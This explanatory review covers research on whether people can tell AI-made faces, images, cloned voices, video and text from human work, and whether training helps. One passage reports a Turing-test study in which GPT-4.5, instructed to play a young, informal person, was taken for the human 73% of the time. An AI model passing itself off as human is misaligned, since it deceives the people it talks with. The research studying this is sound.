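# Can people learn to tell AI-generated images, audio and text from human-made ones?

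## How researchers test whether people can spot AI-made media

AI-made media are images, audio, video or text produced wholly or mainly by a generative AI model. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people can tell them from human-made media, and whether training or practice helps. The answer matters when people have to act on a picture, a voice or a page of writing. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-made picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues describe the incident in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), where they also point to fraud against businesses and individuals, and to political influence campaigns. In *Is it Cake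 or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, Ramos raises similar concerns about student essays and application statements.

These experiments use four kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, one to make images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs, which makes the images more realistic. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, usually from a written description; Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly work this way. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a particular person to generate new sentences in that person's voice. Large language models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, write text by predicting one word fragment after another. People call AI-made media a deepfake when it passes for a recording of a real person or event, though some researchers use the word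 for any realistic AI image.

### The tests

In the simplest test, a person sees or hears one item and answers "real" or "AI". Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed participants one face at a time from a set of 80 photographs and 80 GAN-generated faces, and allowed ten seconds for each answer. Sometimes a chair or a lamp appeared instead, and participants were supposed not to respond, which let the researchers exclude people who were clicking without looking. Other teams set easier or harder conditions. In a 2026 experiment by Kamali and colleagues, US government analysts could zoom in and look for as long as they liked.

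A side-by-side test shows one AI-made item and one human-made item and asks which is AI-made. Gray and colleagues also ran this version, with new participants and with faces paired by apparent gender and ethnicity. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, used the same kind of test for writing. A person and a GPT model each explained the same short story. The judge read both answers, one after the other, and then picked the AI's answer or, on other trials, the human's.

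Asking people to pick the AI-made item from a pair removes response bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the item. A viewer who is suspicious of everything on the internet will call many real photographs AI if she sees them one at a time. If she sees a real one beside an AI-generated one, she has to choose the one that looks more artificial, so her general suspicion no longer affects her answer. The only bias left is a habit of picking the left-hand or earlier item, and researchers deal with that by varying where the AI item appears. The drawback is that people can seldom make this comparison in daily life, because someone scrolling through a feed sees each picture without a real counterpart.

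Pair accuracy, a related score, is easy to confuse with the result of a side-by-side test. Kamali and colleagues built their image set from matched pairs but showed their analysts one image at a time, and they counted a pair as correct only if the analyst judged both images correctly. Guessing therefore yields 25% instead of 50%. Response bias still affects this score, since a viewer who calls everything AI gets every pair wrong.

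Live conversation is the oldest format. In Alan Turing's imitation game, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, an interrogator exchanges text with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. At some point a machine replaces the man, and it passes if the interrogator still cannot tell them apart. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes a related test in which participants interacted online with human and AI teammates, then labelled them "AI", "human" or "not sure". The researchers reported the "not sure" answers but left them out of the detection score. In a conversation, the judge can ask questions that might expose a machine. But conversations take far longer than looking at a picture, so each person can judge only a few partners, which makes individual scores imprecise.

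### Hits, false alarms and d′

Researchers usually score these tests by treating "AI" as the thing to detect. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that a person correctly calls AI-made. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-made items that the person wrongly calls AI-made. Accuracy is the share of all items that the person judges correctly. When a test has equal numbers of AI-made and human-made items, accuracy equals ½ + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2, and guessing gives 50%. *Signal Detection Theory*, a University of Birmingham handout for students, includes this formula.

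Accuracy reflects both sensitivity, which is how well a person separates AI-made from human-made items, and response bias, which is a tendency to favor one answer. Psychologists prefer to measure the two separately, and the standard method is signal detection theory. It assumes that every item seems more or less artificial to the person judging it. AI-made items seem more artificial on average, but the two groups overlap because some real photographs look more artificial than some AI-made ones. The person sets a threshold and answers "AI" for any item that seems more artificial than that. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, and bias depends on where the person sets the threshold.

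The two measures come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about +1, and 16% has a z of about −1. A d′ (read "d-prime") of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. A criterion below 0 means that the person leans towards answering "AI", and one above 0 means that they lean towards "real". Stanislaw and Todorov warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that some authors leave out the minus sign in the criterion formula, which reverses these two meanings.

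A hypothetical test with 50 AI-made and 50 real images shows why researchers separate the ability to tell them apart from a tendency to favor one answer. Ruth is suspicious, so she labels 45 of the AI images as AI, but also 25 of the real ones. Karl tends to assume images are real, so he catches only 25 of the AI images but mislabels just 5 real ones. Both get 70 answers out of 100 right, as does Ines, who favors neither answer.

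| Viewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Karl | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Ines | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Ruth and Karl are equally good at telling AI-made items from human-made ones and differ only in how readily they call an item AI-made. Ines is less sensitive to the difference but just as accurate, because she isn't biased toward either answer, whereas Ruth and Karl each lose some correct answers to their bias.

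Karl's row also shows why a hit rate near 50% does not prove guessing. He and the coin-flipper both miss half the fakes, but the coin-flipper also calls half the real photographs AI, while Karl calls only a tenth of them AI. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody could tell the two apart. Lower hit rates need the same caution. In Alkhofi's translation test, one of those that Ramos reviewed, instructors recognised 28% of the machine translations. That number could come from people who cannot tell the difference, or from people who can but seldom say "machine". Testing people on AI-made items alone is worse still, since anybody who answers "AI" every time gets full marks. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

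Biases as strong as Ruth's or stronger do occur, though the most extreme cases here involve AI models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared AI models with people as judges. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 68% of the real photographs as AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick labelled about nine in ten of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as real.

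A d′ below zero means that the fakes looked more real to the viewer than the photographs did. Gray and colleagues take such scores as a sign of hyperrealism, the finding that people judge some AI-made faces real more often than photographs of real people. Perfect scores cause a problem because the z of 100% is infinite. To avoid this, researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI-made items before dividing, and they adjust false alarms in the same way. A participant who spots all three AI teammates then gets a hit rate of 3.5/4, or 87.5%. The theory behind d′ also assumes that the impressions left by each kind of item follow a bell curve, and that both curves have the same spread. Researchers can test this assumption with graded answers, such as ratings of how sure the viewer is, but Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain "real" or "AI" answers are not enough.

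Percentages from one-item and side-by-side tests are not directly comparable either. To predict a side-by-side score, Stanislaw and Todorov divide d′ by the square root of two and convert the result back into a proportion. Ruth and Karl, who each scored 70% on single images, should score about 82% on pairs from the same set, even though they are no better at spotting fakes.

### When fakes are rare

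To judge how far to trust her suspicions, a viewer needs to know the base rate, meaning how common fakes are, as well as her hit rate and false-alarm rate. Experimenters often use equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, as Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues did in May and June 2024 in the large online experiment reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). The proportion is different in most places where people see pictures.

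Suppose that 20 images out of 1,000 are AI-made, and that a viewer judges 80% of each kind correctly. She flags 16 of the 20 AI images, but also 196 of the 980 real ones. Only 16 of her 212 flags are right, or about 7.5%. If half of the 1,000 images had been AI-made, she would have flagged 400 AI images and 100 real ones, and 80% of her flags would have been right.

Her "real" verdicts are more reliable, with 784 of 788 correct, but 98% of the images were real to begin with. For even half her flags to be right at the same hit rate, she would have to cut her false alarms from 196 to 16, a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. A picture desk that rejected every photograph she flagged would reject mostly genuine ones. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, a larger share of flags would be correct at a school where half the essays came from a chatbot, but a fifth of the honest pupils would still be wrongly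 flagged.

### Limits of the tests

Participants in most of these experiments know that they are looking for fakes. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) points out that people outside the laboratory judge an image in a fraction of a second, often without considering that it might be synthetic. In a chatbot experiment by Kober and colleagues, which Ramos reviewed, people who knew that their partner might be a machine did far better than people who did not. A few researchers have tried to avoid alerting participants. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, some participants watched five videos, one of them a deepfake, and then answered only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Scores from tests that tell participants to look for fakes probably overstate what people notice unprompted.

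Researchers also choose the test items, and they often pick the most convincing ones. For their 2025 experiment, Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look AI-made at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they later generated 482 images from a sample of the same prompts and kept all of them. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected ones. A hand-picked set represents deliberate fakery reasonably well, since people who want to deceive also discard their failures, but it represents ordinary AI images poorly.

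The choice of real items also matters. Gray and colleagues found that their photographs had slightly stronger colours than their GAN faces. Viewers might have used this difference to tell the two apart without spotting artifacts, the visible errors that generators leave behind, but the researchers found little sign that anyone had.

Another limitation is the delay between making the images and publishing the results. The 450 images came from tools of early 2024, including versions 5 and 6 of Midjourney, but the paper appeared in April 2025. The analyst study of June 2026 used the same collection. Output from newer generators tends to be harder to detect. Gray and colleagues attribute scores below those of earlier studies to the more advanced GAN that generated their faces, and Zhao and colleagues found that people had more trouble identifying text from GPT-5 than text from GPT-4. *Human Factors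 in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes detection as "a moving target" because people see more AI images every year and may learn new cues from them. An old score may therefore overstate how well people detect output from today's generators, or understate it if viewers have improved.

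## How untrained people score on images, voices, video and text

On average, people score slightly better than guessing, but the true difference may be zero. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with a total of 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was about 56%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages that fit the data) of 49% to 62%. People scored 62% on audio, 57% on video, 53% on images and 52% on text. None of these averages differs reliably from the 50% expected from guessing. The audio average is based on only eight results, and its interval runs from 38% to 83%.

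The intervals are wide partly because the experiments gave very different results. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, also found that accuracy varied widely and that researchers measured it in too many ways for easy comparison. The pooled figure of 56% may not describe any particular test well. It is also dated, since Diel and colleagues last searched for papers in October 2024.

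A survey that covers several media avoids some of these problems. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) asked 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China to judge portraits, news articles or recordings of literary passages. Participants scored below 50% on images and slightly higher on text and audio, and in all three countries they mistook most of the AI-made items for human work. Jonas Ricker, one of the researchers, says in CASA's *New Findings from AI Research* that age, education, political views and media literacy made little difference. But the fieldwork ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

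### Faces that look more real than photographs

Much of the pessimism about people's ability to detect AI-generated media goes back to one experiment on faces. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) matched 400 photographs with 400 faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator developed at Nvidia. Each of 315 people judged whether 128 of the faces were real or generated, and average accuracy was 48.2%.

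Another 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. The difference, which made headlines, was 7.7%, or about a third of a point. The raters gave only their impression of each face and didn't have to decide whether to believe a stranger or send one money.

The 48.2% average combines very different results for white faces and other faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed the answers and found that people judged 69.5% of the white AI faces to be human, against 52.2% of the white human faces. For other faces, the two figures were almost equal, at about 51%. Miller and colleagues then showed the white faces to 124 new participants, all white Americans, who judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the human faces to be human. Their average d′ was −0.49, which means that on average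 they did worse than if they had guessed.

Miller and colleagues explain this hyperrealism with a theory from the psychology of face recognition. It represents each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, such as nose length or the distance between the eyes. Most faces lie close to the average, and distinctive ones lie further out. A GAN learns what is statistically common in its training pictures, so it tends to produce faces near the average. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were white, which would make its white faces the most typical.

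To test the idea, the team asked 610 other people to rate the same faces on 14 attributes, without mentioning AI. These raters did find the AI faces more average, familiar and attractive than the photographs, and less memorable. Viewers in the detection test had mostly misread these differences, taking well-proportioned, familiar and forgettable faces for human when such faces were more often AI-made. They correctly treated attractiveness and symmetry as signs of AI, but this did not make up for their other errors. A computer model using only the ratings sorted the faces with 94% accuracy.

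The explanation is incomplete, because about half of the hyperrealism effect remained after the researchers accounted for all 14 attributes in their statistical model. But it does fit a later result. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues had found with StyleGAN2, and the hyperrealism disappeared. Participants judged 57% of the AI faces and 26% of the photographs to be AI, an accuracy of 65.5%. They had less than three seconds to look at each face, but they were not complete novices, because each had first studied eight labelled examples and done a few practice trials with feedback.

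### Diffusion images, from portraits to crowds

Diffusion models can generate whole scenes, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. In a 2024 online experiment by Kamali and colleagues, visitors to a public website correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. Those figures exclude 68 AI images and 4 photographs that over 90% of viewers got right, so the full set was easier. Of the people who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. But the participants had chosen to visit a website about spotting fakes, so they may have been better at it than the general public.

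Kamali and colleagues also varied how long people could look at each image. Viewers correctly identified 72% of the AI images when they had one second and 82% when they had 20 seconds. Their accuracy on real photographs stopped rising after five seconds, at 77%. Extra time can help viewers find errors in AI images, but they seldom find anything in a real photograph that proves it is real.

The errors that took longest to find were in objects, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. When viewers explained their suspicions, 61% of their comments concerned anatomy and only 21% concerned objects that could not work. But the researchers found such objects in 59% of the 218 harder images they checked by hand.

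Other large tests gave lower scores. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players worldwide of Microsoft's online Real or Not Quiz. The players were right 62% of the time. They identified 63% of the AI images, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), so they must have mistaken more than a third of the real photographs for AI images. GAN images were the hardest, and players missed 55% of them. Roca and colleagues warn against attributing this to the type of model, because they think the look of an image comes from the training data.

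The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on faces. Kamali and colleagues found that portraits were harder to judge than pictures of whole bodies or posed groups. Microsoft's players scored higher on portraits than on natural scenes, 65% against 59% according to Particle News. Roca and colleagues attribute this to people's inborn skill with faces.

The teams probably disagree because they compared portraits with different kinds of images. All of Kamali's images showed people, and the wider shots added hands, clothes, tools and other bodies. Viewers know what these should look like, so a hand with six fingers is obviously wrong to them. A landscape contains far fewer such things, and its trees can have any number of branches. If so, a picture gets easier to judge as it shows more things that a viewer can check, and landscapes and tightly cropped GAN headshots would be among the hardest.

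Kamali's results fit this pattern only loosely. Viewers identified 73% of AI portraits, 77% of full-body images and 76% of posed groups, but only 73% of candid groups, which were the most complex scenes. The team left out the easiest images, which probably narrowed the gaps, because obvious errors were hardest to avoid in pictures that were not portraits. Real portraits were also harder to recognise than other real photographs. The researchers suggest this is because photographers retouch so many portraits that real ones can look artificial.

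Generators have improved since these images were made. The research institute Epoch AI has measured the change with a single kind of test. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Both figures are hit rates, so without the matching false-alarm rate, the 54% does not prove that people were guessing. The 17-point fall probably does mean that newer images are harder to identify, because the alternative, that people have become more trusting of pictures in general, seems unlikely.

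*Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, by the market-research firm Conjointly, found that 25% of US consumers got at least 70% of its images right in 2023, but only 9% did in 2025. Someone guessing at random on Conjointly's 12-image test would reach that score about 7% of the time. Knowing the person in the picture may not help much. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that recent tools can produce convincing new pictures of people whom viewers already know. In July 2026 an expert told CBS News, for *Can you spot an AI image?*, that the old giveaways, distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, had largely disappeared.

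### Voices and video

The people who judged Firefly faces for Ivory and colleagues also judged voices. They heard 20 real speakers and 20 clones made with ElevenLabs software, all reading short sentences, and could play each clip once. They labelled 51% of the clones and 44% of the real voices as AI. The 172 listeners were right 54% of the time, slightly but reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their d′ was 0.20, compared with 0.85 for faces.

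Skill at judging faces explained only about 2% of the variation in skill at judging voices, and even that link may have been due to chance. Listeners who said they paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate. Many relied on inflection, the rise and fall of the voice, which tended to make them judge voices real but did not make them more accurate. Earlier research that Ivory and colleagues summarise found generic computer voices easier to detect than clones of particular people, though accuracy stayed below 60%.

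A clone can also fool listeners about who is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played people pairs of clips and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they identified about 60% of AI voices as AI. The 80% measures only how often listeners matched a clone to the speaker, and a listener may think a clone sounds like her brother while still suspecting that it is AI. The resemblance may be enough for a fraudster who phones a family, because nobody has asked the person who answers to judge whether the voice is real.

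People told real political speeches from fabricated ones more accurately when they could hear and see the speaker than when they had only the words. Groh and colleagues (2024) report this in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, based on five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants were given real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump as transcripts, audio, video, or some combination of these. They relied more on how the politician spoke than on what he said. Fabrications with computer-generated voices were harder to detect than the same videos with a voice actor, so better speech software had already removed one of the cues.

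Kamali and colleagues' summary of earlier research also describes people as much better than random at detecting video deepfakes, perhaps because people are good at following how a face moves. But most of those older deepfakes altered a face or mouth in a real recording. Newer generators make the entire clip, so there is no join between real and artificial parts to notice, and the old scores are weak evidence of how well people will detect these newer videos.

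### Text and conversation

Even before ChatGPT, people did no better than guessing at telling AI-generated text from human writing. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether short self-descriptions for job, dating and holiday-rental sites were written by a person or an early GPT model. They were right 50% to 52% of the time.

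The readers tended to agree on which texts sounded human, and they relied on the same cues, such as the word "I", contractions like "don't", and mentions of family. These cues did not separate the two kinds of text, since a language model trained on human self-descriptions also writes about family. Readers also treated grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, which Kamali and colleagues cite as a flawed rule of thumb. The researchers exploited these shared habits by selecting AI texts that had the cues readers trusted, and people judged those texts human more often than texts that humans had written.

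A study of poetry found a similar reversal. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery gave 1,634 people poems by famous poets, from Chaucer to living writers, mixed with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Accuracy was 46.6%, slightly but reliably below chance. The imitations were simpler and easier to follow. Porter and Machery suggest that readers unused to poetry mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence produced by AI.

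Being able to question the writer does not always help. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people exchanged text messages for five minutes with a human and an AI model at the same time, then said which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of cases. The researchers had given the model a few lines of instructions, which anybody could write, to play a young, informal person. Without those instructions, people picked it only 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they could usually recognise a weak machine.

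### Comparing the scores

The table gives the main results. Its hit and false-alarm rates for the face and voice tests come from the published shares of items that people judged real or human.

| Test | Published | Generator | People | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, white faces | 2022 | StyleGAN2 | 315 | 31% | 48% | 41% |
| Nightingale and Farid, other faces | 2022 | StyleGAN2 | 315 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
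| Miller and colleagues, white faces | 2023 | StyleGAN2 | 124 | 34% | 49% | 43% |
| Kamali and colleagues, pictures of people | 2025 | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | 37,568 | 76% | 26% | 75% |
| Roca and colleagues, mixed images | 2025 | Several | 12,500 | 63% | – | 62% |
| Das, older images | undated | Early Midjourney | – | 71% | – | – |
| Das, newer images | undated | Models since 2025 | – | 54% | – | – |
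| Ivory and colleagues, faces | 2026 | Firefly | 172 | 57% | 26% | 65% |
| Ivory and colleagues, voices | 2026 | ElevenLabs | 172 | 51% | 44% | 54% |
| Jakesch and colleagues, self-descriptions | 2023 | Early GPT models | 4,600 | – | – | 50–52% |
| Porter and Machery, poems | 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5 | 1,634 | – | – | 47% |

Nearly all the results clearly above chance come from diffusion images, and the best come from images made with early 2024 tools. These results show that people can sometimes tell AI images from real ones, but they are weaker evidence about the images people see now, because Das reports a lower hit rate for recent models. Even in 2024, accuracy varied widely between images. In Kamali's collection, before the easiest images were removed, the share of viewers who correctly identified an AI image ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the image, and some real photographs were judged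 to be AI-generated by 72% of the people who saw them.

People can score near or below 50% because they notice little difference or because they misinterpret the difference they notice. Ivory's listeners seem to have heard hardly any difference between clones and real voices. The people who judged StyleGAN2 faces saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and Porter and Machery's readers probably did the same with poems. People who misread a cue might improve quickly once somebody explains what it means, but those who hear no difference first need a cue to listen for, and better generators leave fewer cues.

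## Whether training and experience improve detection

Training usually raises the share of AI images that people catch. It is harder to show that training makes people better at telling AI images from real ones, because studying many fakes can also make them more likely to call real images fake.

### Lessons about visible errors

The most common training shows people the errors that generators make. In their second experiment, Nightingale and Farid gave new participants examples of these errors, then told them after each of 128 faces whether they had judged it correctly. Chen, Seo and colleagues report in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* that the trained participants scored about ten percentage points higher than untrained people. The trained participants' scores did not rise during the test, so the feedback probably added little.

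In *Testing human ability to detect 'deepfake' images of human faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) had less success training people with labelled examples, written advice, or written advice with reminders. According to Gray and colleagues, each trained group scored around 60%, which was not reliably better than the untrained group.

Gray and colleagues gave participants a lesson of about five minutes. Participants saw six AI faces, each captioned to point out a flaw, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the six captioned faces again. Trained people identified 51% of AI faces, against 31% for a separate untrained group. But average d′, a measure of how well people tell the two kinds of face apart, rose only from −0.49 to −0.07, where 0 is chance. The lesson stopped people from systematically taking AI faces for real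 ones, but left them no better than guessing. In the side-by-side test, where being more suspicious of every face cannot help, accuracy was 42% without the lesson and 48% with it.

The lesson also helped super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Their hit rate was 41% and their d′ 0.02 without training, compared with 64% and 0.74 with it. Training raised d′ by a similar amount in both groups. Gray and colleagues argue that super-recognisers would have gained less if they had already been spotting these flaws, so they probably rely on something else. In earlier research by Dunn and colleagues, super-recognisers paid less attention to how familiar or memorable a face looked, two impressions that mislead most viewers.

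An organisation that wants people who are good at detecting AI-generated media should still test that skill directly. Dunn says in PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that some of the people best at spotting AI faces were not super-recognisers. Another study that Gray and colleagues cite found that super-recognisers had no advantage on deepfake videos.

Chen and colleagues trained 237 Americans in two sessions and tested them before, between and after the sessions. Some participants studied artifacts in AI faces. Others pressed a button to see three real faces and then an AI face of the same race or gender, and a third group did both. After one session, the average share of AI faces correctly identified rose from 52% to 71%, while accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59%. These averages imply that d′, which measures how well people distinguish AI faces from real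 ones regardless of any bias toward answering "AI", roughly doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. But every group received training, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The second session didn't help. Among people who studied only artifacts, accuracy on real faces fell again, from 59% to 54%. Chen and colleagues think these people learned to call too many faces AI-generated because their lessons contained no real faces.

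### Lessons about the whole face

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, started from the finding that viewers misread how average-looking AI faces are. They asked 45 people to rate faces on distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The training had six blocks of 96 trials. Participants learned which faces were AI-made but were not told how AI and human faces differed on these qualities.

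*People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports a test in which participants saw two real faces and one AI face and picked the AI one. Average accuracy rose from 40%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, to 80%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that is a rise in d′ from about 0.2 to about 1.65. Because participants had to pick one face out of three, a greater general suspicion that faces are AI-generated can't explain the improvement.

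Scores rose from 40% to 80%, a much larger gain than any artifact lesson produced, and all 45 participants improved. A control study, in which people took the tests twice, ruled out practice as the cause. A Canadian team then repeated the training with new people, and Dawel and colleagues call the results equally strong. MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports the Canadian gain as "nearly 30 per cent" after less than an hour. That is smaller than the original gain, whether it means percentage points or a proportion of the starting score, but it may come from a different test.

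### Five lessons compared

Most of these experiments used only faces. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, used a wider range of pictures, including portraits, everyday scenes and viral fakes. They recruited 1,200 Americans and kept 1,112 after excluding careless or unusual responses. Each person received one of five short lessons or none, then judged ten AI images and five real ones.

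The written lesson described five kinds of error: malformed bodies, a too-perfect look, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and culturally implausible scenes. The illustrated lesson added an example image for each. A game asked people to click on the errors in the same images against a timer. The feedback lesson gave people ten images to judge and told them whether they were right, without describing any errors. The last lesson explained in a paragraph how image generators work.

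The researchers then registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with 600 new people, of whom they kept 561. The table gives accuracy on AI images (the hit rate) and on real images. The paper calls real images that people judge to be real "true positives". The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Lesson | AI images, first study | Real images, first study | d′, first study | AI images, repeat | Real images, repeat | d′, repeat |
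|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.45 |
| Written | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 1.59 |
| Illustrated | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.84 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.43 |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 1.54 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | 71.8% | 80.2% | 1.43 |

The paper's main result is that the illustrated lesson raised the hit rate by 13 points in the first study. But d′ rose only from 1.28 to 1.49, while the criterion fell from 0.35 to 0.09. If the criterion had stayed the same, the improvement in d′ would have raised the hit rate to only about 65%. The other nine points came from participants being more willing to call an image AI.

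In the repeat, the illustrated lesson again raised the hit rate by about 13 points, and accuracy on real images stayed the same. The game raised it by nine points, a statistically reliable gain, but people were no better at telling AI-generated images from real ones because their accuracy on real images fell by almost as much.

Geissler and colleagues' tests do not establish their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. They had decided in advance that a difference of less than five points would be too small to matter, but for the illustrated lesson in the first study, the data were consistent with anything from a one-point gain in accuracy to a nine-point loss. The results for the other lessons were also inconclusive, except that the game clearly reduced accuracy on real images in the repeat study. With only five real images per person, the experiment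 could not measure such losses precisely.

The researchers also asked whether people would share the images. In the first study, people who had seen the illustrated lesson said they would share 6% of the AI images they had recognised, compared with 15% for untrained people. The repeat study found no reliable reduction.

### Training intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues tested a longer lesson on 32 US intelligence analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes showing them 50 AI images and 7 real ones. The real images had blemishes such as compression marks, which taught the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-made. One group judged image set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, and the other judged them in the opposite order.

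The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 points from 72%, mainly because accuracy on real photographs rose by 14 points. Unfortunately, both figures come from a term in the regression that compares set A with set B, instead of scores before and after training. The paper's other regression coefficients make it possible to compare each set with itself:

| Images | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
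|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

The average gain is therefore five or six points. The same calculation gives a gain of about eight points on AI images and three on real ones, so most of the improvement came from catching more fakes. The paper's separate signal detection analysis avoids the problem by averaging across the two groups. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, with a small and unreliable shift towards answering "AI".

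This is still a good result because accuracy on real images did not fall, whereas it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The analysts' comments also became more specific. Before the lesson they wrote things like "something looks off", and afterwards one pointed out that a chair seat was floating.

### How long the gains last

Neither Gray and colleagues nor Kamali and colleagues tested people again later. Geissler and colleagues retested people after two weeks, by which time nearly a third of the participants in their first study had dropped out. In that study, people who had seen the illustrated lesson caught 68% of AI images and those who had no lesson caught 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the repeat study, the lesson group still caught reliably more, 78% compared with 69%. But they were also slightly less accurate on real images, so their advantage in d′ had shrunk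 to about 0.16.

A training tool called DISCERN-AI seems to have a more lasting effect. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes tests with more than 600 participants, including an untrained group, and a surprise test 20 days after training. Training raised people's accuracy from below chance to above it, and they identified more AI faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI.

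Part of the tool teaches people to ignore misleading signs, such as smooth skin or smiling. This may help explain why the gains last, because it is easier to remember that a familiar rule is wrong than to remember five categories of error. The advice about skin contradicts Geissler and colleagues' lesson, which lists glossy skin as a sign of AI. Both may be right for the images each team used, but a person who learned one could do worse on the other team's test.

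### Text, audio and long experience

Feedback seems to work better for text than it did in Geissler and colleagues' ten-image lesson. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't*, Milička and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI model. People told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate than people told only at the end.

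The highest scores for text come from people who had no detection training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested five people who often used AI for writing. The five participants caught 92.7% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of human ones, which implies a d′ of about 3.3. People who did not use AI for writing scored close to chance.

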